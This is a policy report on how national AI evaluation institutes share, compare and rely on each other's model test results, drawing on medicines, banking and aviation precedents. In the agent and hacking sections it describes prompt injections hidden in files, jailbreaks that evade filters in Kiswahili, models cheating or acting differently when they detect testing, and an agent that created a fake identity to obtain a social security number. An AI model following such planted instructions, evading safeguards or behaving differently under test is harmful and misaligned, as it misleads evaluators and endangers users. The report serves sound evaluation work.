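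For years the FDA removed trade secrets from inspection reports before sending them to Europe, the EMA told the trade publication Pink Sheet. That changed in August 2017, when EU officials signed a new commitment, which the FDA has published. US law allows the agency to give foreign governments certain trade secrets in limited circumstances. The FDA's commissioner first had to certify that the EU bodies had the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them.

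The EU bodies promised that if someone requested the material under the EU's access-to-documents law, they would rely in good faith on any exceptions that applied. They also promised to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliament tried to obtain it, or if EU law changed in a way that affected their promises. They don't have to resist disclosure if the sponsor of the information, normally the drug company, has given written permission. In 2010, the EMA had made a stricter promise, reproduced in the FDA's *EMA Europe*, to publish nothing without the FDA's agreement or a similar authorisation, unless the EU's court required it.

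The FDA still decides what to send. It also controls which national regulators in Europe can receive trade secrets, because each regulator's country needs its own arrangement with the FDA. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency had to sign an arrangement with each EU country before it could share unredacted inspection reports.

Written permission would work just as well for an AI developer. But the EU bodies also had to certify that they had the authority to obtain the trade secrets in inspection reports by other means. AISI could not truthfully certify this for an unreleased model, because it needs the developer's consent for access. Medicines agencies also do much the same job as each other. A drug company that wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic needs approval on both, so it has reason to want the agencies to talk to each other. A developer that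 needs no approval in the receiving country gains much less from sharing.

### Banking supervisors

Banking supervisors share information about each large international bank through a college, a standing group of supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) makes the home supervisor responsible for designing the college. A small "core" college can see detailed material, such as the bank's capital plans, while a wider "universal" college discusses the bank's general risks. One reason for the split is that supervisors tend to share less as the group gets bigger. A host supervisor left out of the college can ask why, and the home supervisor should explain.

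Before bank supervisors agree to share confidential information, they consider whether the bank does enough business across the border to justify sharing it. They also ask whether the receiver's law protects information as strictly as their own, and whether the receiver can keep secrets in practice, given its record and political credibility. The sender decides how much to share with each group, and every supervisor remains responsible for its own decisions.

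EU law often requires a non-EU authority to have equivalent secrecy rules before information can be shared with it, as Banco de España's *Guidelines amending Guidelines EBA/GL/2022/04 on the equivalence of confidentiality regimes* explains, and the EU assesses those rules centrally. In December 2025, the European Banking Authority confirmed that the rules covering certain authorities in Australia, China, Montenegro, Peru, Serbia and the UK met this standard (EBA, 2025). This doesn't oblige anyone to share information with them. But the inclusion of China's financial regulator shows that officials can assess a country's secrecy law separately from their political relations with it, and the EU could assess AI institutes in the same way.

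A college for each frontier developer would fit tiered disclosure well, with a few experienced institutes in the core and other host states outside it. But a bank usually has a branch or subsidiary in the host country, so the host supervisor has local information to offer in return. A country where people only use an American model over the internet has less to offer, though it could report misuse and failures in its own languages. The home supervisor also has to want a college. If the United States ran one for OpenAI or Anthropic, it would choose the members, and after the September dispute even AISI couldn't be sure of a place in the core.

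## Making one institute's results usable by another

Two competent institutes can test the same model and report different scores, because a score depends on the testers' choices as well as the model. An institute that receives another's results needs to know whether a difference is large enough to need explaining and, if so, which choices could explain it.

### Where the differences come from

Sometimes institutes test slightly different versions of a model. A developer may update the model between their tests without changing its name. Companies that run open-weight models for customers may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), which can make the answers worse.

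Testers also choose the prompt and the tools. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when prompted to reason step by step. If it has a tool for running code, it can also check its arithmetic.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report about 30%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 97% (1 − 0.7^10), if the attempts are independent. The 97% figure is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, and the 30% figure is a better guide to how often an ordinary user would get a good answer the first time.

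Then someone has to grade the answers. Software can mark a multiple-choice test, but deciding whether a long reply would help a fraudster takes judgement. Institutes often use another language model, known as an LLM judge, because it is fast and cheap. LLM judges and human graders can disagree a good deal, particularly in languages other than English.

A model's refusal to do a task is easy to mistake for inability. If a model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 60 of the other 70, an institute that counts refusals as failures will report 60%, while one that excludes them will report 86%. Neither figure measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, since the refused tasks might be harder or easier than the rest.

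### The Network

The government institutes study these differences together through the Network, which dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the present name on 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and said that the UK would coordinate the network (*Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name dropped the word "safety", and the members committed to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Their reasons for taking part differ. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,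 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the American aim as furthering practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The Network produces joint tests and written guidance. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the members agreed evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages. The members had not settled how much to disclose, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

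### The pilot of November 2024

For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), and a test of knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU). The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to study the testing process.

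| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

(The F1 score combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little it adds.)

The Singaporean and American teams used the same eight worked examples in their prompts for the mathematics problems, yet their first scores were more than six points apart. The three institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software extracted the final answer from the text. After they corrected this, the two teams' scores almost matched.

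The reading scores differed for another reason. No team had made a mistake, but each had prompted the model differently. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving a detailed prompt. The British team used basic instructions with no worked examples, and the Singaporean team used basic instructions with four. A reader who saw only the British and American scores might think they came from two different models.

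Only the American institute ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, so some of that gap may come from the test.

The institutes suggested registering methods before testing begins. But their debugging would be much harder to repeat with a frontier model. They could share everything because anyone can download Llama and the questions were public. If the model had been unreleased and the hacking tasks secret, they might not have been free to send each other the logs they needed to explain the gap.

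### Ten languages

The next exercise, published on 10 February 2025 according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated these, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

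Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and reported the scores without saying which model got which. An LLM judge graded every answer as acceptable or not, and then people at the institutes did the same. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, but on privacy English scored below several others.

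The comparison between the graders is more useful now than the scores of two old models. The judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Answers on which judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human grader was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it. An institute that relied on this judge alone would overstate the safety of many models.

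Most languages had few human graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Models also tended to refuse indirectly in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, where a flat refusal can seem rude, so a grader looking for "I can't help with that" could miss some refusals.

Even a good translation does not always produce an equivalent test. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tried to get the model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was not wrong there. Two institutes may grade such an answer differently and each be right for its own country.

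### Agents

The next joint test, in July 2025, covered agents. It was meant mainly to improve methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

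In the fraud and leaks part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting tweets from a file where one tweet contained a password.

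The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. A failure didn't always mean that the model had behaved dangerously. To pass an innocent task, an agent generally had to complete it safely or ask for clarification, so it could fail because it didn't know how to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. An incompetent agent and a dangerous one can therefore get the same score, and the score could rise or fall as agents become more competent, even if they are no more or less cautious. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each type of task separately.

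Grading agents was also harder than grading chat answers, since the grader has to follow a long series of actions. Depending on the language, one LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, the judges classed moving money out of stolen accounts as an innocent task. France's institute noticed that the instructions asked the judge to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It tried a version without that question.

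The simulated tools also caused problems. The GitHub search tool didn't accept search terms that work on the real site, so agents that knew GitHub well made errors. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One of these agents created a fake identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

For the hacking part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 40 difficult tasks (Cybench) and 79 easier ones (Intercode). The European Commission had this work in mind when it described the AI Office as one of the members that ran the tests, in European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Each model had ten attempts per task and normally up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a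 time:

- The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on the success rate.
- Changing the agent's prompt, or removing one of its tools, made no significant difference.
- A higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) hurt one model but not the other.
- Doubling the token limit barely helped, although one model had hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench.
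- On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide.

The results on prompts and token limits seem to contradict the pilot, where both affected scores. The results probably differ because a token limit lowers a score only when the model could have used more tokens, and a better prompt does little for a task the model can't do anyway. Institutes therefore can't rely on a standard correction, such as adding five points for a basic prompt. They have to measure the effect of each setting on the model and benchmark in question.

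### Who could repeat the joint tests

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three exercises. The lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools every time. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran theirs in the agent exercise. The United States took no part in that exercise, although the testers used its version of Cybench.

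Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. The records can't show whether either country wanted to do more. Canada is wealthy, which suggests that a lack of money doesn't fully explain their limited role.

The agent exercise showed why this division of work matters. Its LLM judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute was well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the judges. The Network had no Indian member to check Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a joint test.

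### British and American tests of individual models

The British and American institutes have also tested particular models together. The AI Security Institute published the joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024. A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

The American and British institutes worked jointly but ran separate sets of tests, and their hacking results conflicted. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best of the older models in the comparison. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. A regulator who saw only one institute's result would have thought o1 was better or worse at hacking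 than the older models, depending on which result it was. Because the report included both, readers could at least see the disagreement.

Joint work continued in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment, made with CAISI, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test by the whole Network after the 2025 agent exercise.

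### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into guidance, *Best Practice*, which it completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software or an LLM judge grades automatically.

An evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. It then looks for a benchmark that measures this, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. When comparing models, it should grade them all the same way, but the prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, the evaluator should give each model a prompt that works for it.

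An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score on a set of questions goes up may end up with a prompt that works only for those questions. The document therefore recommends dividing the benchmark into three parts: a handful of questions for early experiments, typically 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% that the evaluator doesn't use until the final test. It calls failing to keep these parts separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

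Evaluators should keep full logs of what the tested model and any LLM judge wrote. They should also record the model version, the company that ran it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, including whether safeguards were on. They should check the judge's grades against human grades on a sample of answers. Shared software makes much of this easier. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company) run tests and store results in a standard way, so a second institute can start from the same code.

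The document also covers problems that an average score can hide. A model may cheat by finding the answers online, behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, or refuse in ways the software misses. The Network knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals and recommends looking for them in the logs. Quantisation or a faulty set-up may also degrade a model's performance. To catch this, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's scores or other published ones and investigate any large difference.

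The document doesn't cover tests of agents in any depth. It leaves out tests of safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, the design of new tests, and the interpretation of results. Yet the findings that have most worried governments came largely from the kinds of test it excludes, such as those using AISI's simulated company networks and those that found jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

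This choice is defensible because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and much of the advice on logs and settings also applies to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will focus particularly on agents in their next guidance. But two institutes could follow every recommendation and still disagree about whether a score was alarming.

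### When a gap between two scores means something

When two institutes' results differ, an institute should first check whether chance could explain the difference. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of the similar ones testers might have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this, runs from about 74% to 89%.

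Suppose a second institute tests the model on 100 different questions of the same kind and gets 74%. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error, here 11.3 points, before it counts as evidence of a real difference. The gap of 9 points falls short. Even if the model performed equally well at both institutes, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in eight.

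The 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −2 to 20 points, so the samples are too small to show whether the institutes agree or differ by a large amount. With 400 questions each, the standard error would halve to 2.9 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference. In the pilot, the 9.4-point gap between the British and American reading scores was about 19 times its standard error, because that benchmark has thousands of questions.

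Two scores can differ by enough to pass the test above even when their confidence intervals overlap, so officials who check only for overlap can be misled. For example, the intervals for scores of 83% and 71% overlap between 74% and 79%, but the 12-point gap is just large enough to pass.

The institutes can learn more from 100 questions if they both use the same ones and compare the answers item by item. In the earlier comparison, one institute might have drawn harder questions by bad luck. Using the same questions removes that possibility. Suppose the scores are again 83 and 74, and the answers compare like this:

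| | Right at institute B | Wrong at institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at institute A | 72 | 11 |
| Wrong at institute A | 2 | 15 |

Both institutes got the same result on 87 questions, so only the other 13 provide evidence about the gap. If neither set-up were better, each of those 13 would be as likely to favour A as B. A split of 11 to 2 or more uneven would then occur only about 2% of the time, so the institutes should look for a difference in their methods.

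The same totals could come from 21 questions that only A's model got right and 12 that only B's did. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 16% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a systematic difference. Disagreements in both directions would suggest that the model often gives different answers to the same question, and that both institutes should run each question several times. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because of how the provider's computers group requests.

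Comparing results item by item also shows the institutes which transcripts to read. They can read the 11 transcripts and may find, for example, that B's software cut off eight of the answers, which an average can't show. But both institutes need the questions and the logs, so a government that wants this kind of check has to agree to share them.

Dividing a benchmark between tuning and final testing, as the best-practice document advises, makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps only 25 of 100 questions for the final test, a score near 83% has a standard error of 7.5 points instead of 3.8. The document describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning, but the loss of precision is hard to avoid with a set of 40 hacking tasks.

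### Checking a result without holding the model

A foreign institute usually has no copy of a closed model that another institute tested, but it can still check parts of the result.

The simplest way for one institute to check another's results is to rerun some of the tasks through an account with the developer, as institutes do in pre-release tests. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, ten runs of 100 million tokens each, the size of AISI's longest hacking tests on open-weight models, would cost $5,000. However, the developer may see the questions, and it or its home government can close the account. Leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). But access alone doesn't prove which version of the model is answering.

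Testers can get closer access to a model in a supervised room, where they work on the developer's machines and can't take copies away. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei set up a similar arrangement for its telecoms equipment in Britain, opening a centre in Banbury at its own expense where security-cleared staff could examine its source code. They found serious flaws, but the centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because staff couldn't confirm that the code they inspected matched the code running in British networks. AI testers would likewise need to confirm that the model they examined was the one on the market.

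A fingerprint of the model file can help show whether the model one institute tested is the same as the one in use elsewhere. A standard program turns the file into a short code, and changing even one weight produces a completely different code. If the first institute records the code for the weights it tested, a regulator abroad can compare it with the code for the weights in use in its country, without either side revealing the weights. The calculation takes very little computing, and anyone with the file can do it, so it works well for open-weight models. For a closed model, someone trustworthy has to compute the code on the machines that serve customers. The code also changes when the file is harmlessly converted to another format, and it doesn't reflect changes to the filters around the model.

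An institute can also recognise a model from its answers. In 2024 the Stanford researchers Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent prompts to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and compared the answers with those from Meta's original weights. Eleven gave measurably different answers. This method needs only ordinary access to the service, but it also needs answers from a trusted copy of the model. A foreign institute could therefore apply it to a closed model only if someone had stored reference answers from the original test.

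Some secure hardware, including Nvidia's H100 chip, can isolate a program and its data from the machine's owner, then produce a signed statement identifying the software, known as an attestation. A developer could load its model weights and an institute could load its secret test questions without either seeing the other's. The attestation would link the score to the test code and a fingerprint of the weights, and an institute in another country could verify that link by checking the signature.

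The non-profit OpenMined tried this with AISI and Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret one. In 2025 Cambridge researchers built a similar system, Attestable Audits, and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside it. The slowdown seems modest. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, the secure mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the secret keys used to sign the statements by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. The attacker has to open the machine, which a developer can do when it tests its model in its own data centre. The test would be safer in a building that neither side controls. Governments would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be based in the same country as the developer.

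Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a particular answer came from weights with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the weights. But these proofs take a lot of computation. In 2024 the system zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 short questions would take about 250 hours, and an agent's run of millions of tokens would be infeasible. Frontier models are also far larger, so for now proofs are better suited to spot checks on a few answers. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer ran the stated model on the stated questions. If the testers used a poor prompt or stopped after one attempt, the score could be proven authentic and still understate what the model can do.

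## Relying on a foreign evaluation while keeping the decision

A regulator that is satisfied that a foreign institute's score is genuine and fairly measured must still decide how much weight to give it. It could treat the score as background information, or sign an agreement that obliges it to accept the institute's later findings too. Regulators of medicines, factories and aircraft have tried several arrangements between those extremes.

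### Five degrees of dependence

In the weakest form of reliance, a regulator reads a published foreign evaluation, such as AISI's report on hacking by Chinese open-weight models, and decides for itself how to use the result.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another body's assessment while remaining accountable for the decision. In Singapore, a device that a recognised foreign regulator has approved can get a shorter review, but Singapore's regulator can still ask for more information and makes the final decision. Reliance can be one-sided, since the foreign regulator often doesn't have to take part.

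In a joint assessment, several regulators examine the same product together and then decide separately. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began doing this for medicines in 2013, and other southern African countries later joined. The group makes a recommendation, which each country may reject.

A mutual recognition agreement obliges each side to accept specified findings from the other without repeating the work, usually with an exception for cases where something looks wrong.

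EU countries share a decision-maker for general-purpose AI models, because the European Commission enforces the rules for all 27 member states. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would leave decisions about individual models to national governments, but would monitor their regulatory systems and judge whether those systems were good enough. A country without a certified system couldn't import advanced AI chips.

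| Degree | Who decides | Who answers for the decision | How a state can withdraw | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a result | The host state | The host state | It ignores the result | Nothing |
| Reliance | The host state | The host state | It changes its policy, or does its own review in a particular case | No legal authority |
| Joint assessment | Each state separately | Each state for its own decision | It leaves the group or rejects the joint conclusion | Some control over the questions and timetable |
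| Mutual recognition of specified findings | Each state, using findings it has agreed to accept | Each state for its own decision | It rejects a finding with reasons, suspends the foreign authority or ends the agreement | The freedom to repeat the work routinely |
| Shared decision-maker | The shared body | The shared body, in whichever courts its members have chosen | It leaves the organisation or gets the rules changed | The decision itself |

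When a host state relies on a foreign institute's test result, the institute doesn't normally become liable to people in that state unless an agreement or law makes it liable. A minister who approves a model based on a foreign test therefore can't shift the blame to the testers. The developer's liability for harm usually stays the same whoever tested the model.

### Findings of fact and judgements

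An evaluation file usually contains both findings and judgements. "The model completes this attack in 40% of attempts" is a finding, which another team could test by rerunning the attack. "The risk is acceptable" is a judgement that a rerun could not settle, because it depends on how well a country's hospitals protect their networks, what people there gain from the model and how much danger they will accept.

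A government can accept another country's findings about a model and still decide for itself how to respond, but if it also accepts that country's judgement of whether the model is safe enough, it lets foreign officials choose how much risk its citizens will bear.

Medicines regulators often reach different decisions from the same evidence. In June 2021 the American FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that reduced a protein in patients' brains, although its two main trials conflicted on whether it slowed their decline. In December the European Medicines Agency's expert committee reviewed the same trials and recommended refusing the drug. The agencies disagreed mainly about how much uncertainty to accept in return for a possible benefit.

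Some sentences in a foreign evaluation are harder to classify as findings or advice. "The safeguards are adequate" is worded as a finding but depends on someone's judgment of what is adequate. Even a count of successful jailbreaks depends on which requests the testers chose and which answers they classed as harmful. If no observation could prove a sentence wrong, a host regulator should treat it as advice.

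Risk ratings need particular care, because a "high" in one country may be a "medium" in another. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator with four risk classes that wants to use the decisions of one with three. It first works out how the classes correspond, and learns that the other regulator doesn't require low-risk devices to be registered, so there is no assessment of those devices to rely on.

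### Joint review and factory inspections

Under Project Orbis, which the FDA launched in 2019, regulators in several countries review the same cancer drug at the same time. In the first case, the American, Australian and Canadian regulators approved a drug combination for advanced endometrial cancer on 17 September 2019. They had discussed the evidence together, but each issued its own decision under its own law. Companies have good reason to cooperate because they may enter three markets at once.

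Recognition of factory inspections took much longer to arrange. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) acknowledges that they never fully implemented that part of the deal. They tried again in 2014, this time checking the inspectorates' competence first. The FDA observed European auditors examining Sweden's inspectorate, then observed 13 more audits across the EU, according to RAPS (2017).

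A new version of the mutual recognition agreement between the US and the EU took effect on 1 November 2017. By then, the FDA had recognised the authorities of eight EU countries, including the UK. It recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, in July 2019, more than five years after the second attempt began. Recognition can also be partial. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists Malta's inspectors as capable for human medicines, except sterile ones.

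The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017) separates facts from judgements by specifying that to accept an inspection document "means to rely on the factual findings in such document". An American official who accepts a French report on a drug factory therefore accepts what the inspectors saw there, but the FDA still decides whether to let the factory's drugs into the United States.

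Each side must send a requested document within 30 days. The other side can reject it if, for example, the report is inconsistent or the factory's products turn out to be defective, but it must explain why. Either side can also suspend its recognition of a whole authority. Each side keeps the right to inspect factories in the other's territory, on the understanding that such inspections will be exceptional.

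The arrangement has saved the FDA a fair amount of work. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in the 2019 fiscal year and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA still did 1,065 drug inspections itself in 2023, 621 of them abroad.

GAO also reports that a regulator outside the agreement once sent the FDA a three-page inspection report with too little detail to use. European drug inspectors may have no report to send on sunscreen, because the United States regulates it as a drug and Europe as a cosmetic. AI regulators would often face the same difficulty, because the American review of frontier models covers hacking while the EU's rules also cover harmful manipulation.

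### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators had relied on each other for decades when the FAA, the American aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Foreign authorities then "validated" the aircraft, which meant examining selected matters themselves and relying on the FAA's work for the rest.

The MAX had a new automated system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. In an early safety analysis, MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and many FAA engineers didn't know. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

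The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to find out what had gone wrong with the certification. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), criticised both Boeing and the FAA. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the documents the FAA received didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete system. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (AIN, 2019) adds that Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had come under "undue pressures".

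Foreign authorities that thought they were relying on the FAA were therefore relying partly on Boeing. They needed to ask their own questions about the system and see the evidence behind the answers. Reading the same documents more carefully might not have helped much, since the documents left out what the authorities most needed to know.

But they had kept the power to act. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The FAA cleared a modified version to fly on 18 November 2020. Canada and the EU did their own reviews and test flights and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while China waited until December 2021. Canada and the EU also let pilots disable the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, if it went off by mistake, which the FAA's procedures did not allow.

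The EU's decision came ten weeks after the FAA's, a modest delay for an aircraft that airlines will fly for decades. The same delay would be long for an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. AI regulators would do better to decide which institutes to trust before a model arrives, as the FDA did with European inspectorates.

### Conditions for safe reliance

These cases suggest what a host regulator should secure before it relies on a foreign test of an AI model:

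- The institute is good at this kind of test. Its skill at testing for hacking says little about its biology work, so the host should recognise it for particular subjects, and should watch it work first if it can.
- The institute is independent of the developer, and the file states which results came from the developer's own staff.
- The institute tested the version that people in the host state will use, with the same safeguards. Brazil applies a similar rule to medical devices, which must be "essentially identical" to the ones the foreign regulator approved.
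- The host can see the logs and methods behind the score, under whatever confidentiality terms apply.
- Both the institute and the developer tell the host promptly when the model changes or somebody finds a mistake. The EU-US agreement on factories requires each side to run an alert system for this purpose.
- The host can run its own test, even if it rarely does.

The right to retest is the hardest of these to obtain. A drug inspector can visit a factory, but a host state without legal power over an AI developer needs the developer's permission to test a closed model properly. The European Commission can order access, while most other host regulators would have to negotiate it. Regulators that can't get access should give the foreign result less weight and say so in their decision.

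### One release in three countries

Larkfield 4, the invented model from the hospital hacking test, can show how this might work. Suppose its developer is based in Averna, whose institute tests models but can't block them. Regulators in the host states, Belmar and Corland, can block them. The developer plans to launch on day 45.

| Day | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing agreement, which lets both host regulators see the file | Averna's institute gets version 4.0 |
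| 21 | Jailbreak report | The developer starts training a new filter |
| 28 | Full evaluation file, with the institute's opinion on a separate page | Belmar and Corland receive it |
| 29 | Notice of retest | Corland says it will test the filter in Kiswahili |
| 36 | Decision notice | Belmar permits version 4.0 with the new filter |
| 40 | Retest report | Corland sends its results to the developer, Averna and Belmar |
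| 41 | Two orders | Corland blocks the launch, and Belmar suspends its permission |
| 52 | Second retest report | Corland finds that an improved filter works |
| 54 | Two decision notices | Both host states permit version 4.0 |
| 55 | Launch notice | The developer launches in all three countries |
| 150 | Change notice | The developer announces version 4.1, due in three weeks |
| 162 | Supplement to the file | Averna's institute reports a higher attack rate |
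| 169 | Two decision notices | Belmar restricts version 4.1, and Corland permits it |

The file contains the results from the earlier example: 4 complete attacks in 10 runs with the filters off, and a jailbreak that works on only 2 of 50 harmful requests with the new filter on. The institute considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Belmar's hospitals use the same remote-access software as the practice network, so its regulator accepts the findings without running its own test. The regulator checks that the version in the file is the one the developer will sell. It then makes a stricter judgement than the institute's and forbids hospitals to buy the model with its filters off. The decision notice lists the foreign findings the regulator used and gives Belmar's reasons for the restriction.

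Most people in Corland speak Kiswahili, but Averna tested the filter only in English. Corland's regulator accepts the hacking results but translates the 50 harmful requests into Kiswahili and retries the jailbreak. This time the jailbreak works on 19 of them, far more than chance could explain.

The result matters in Belmar too, although few people there speak Kiswahili, because an attacker can use a translation program. Belmar suspends its permission the next day. The developer delays the launch everywhere because it wants one filter for all its customers. After more training, the jailbreak works on 3 of 50 requests in Kiswahili, and the developer launches ten days late.

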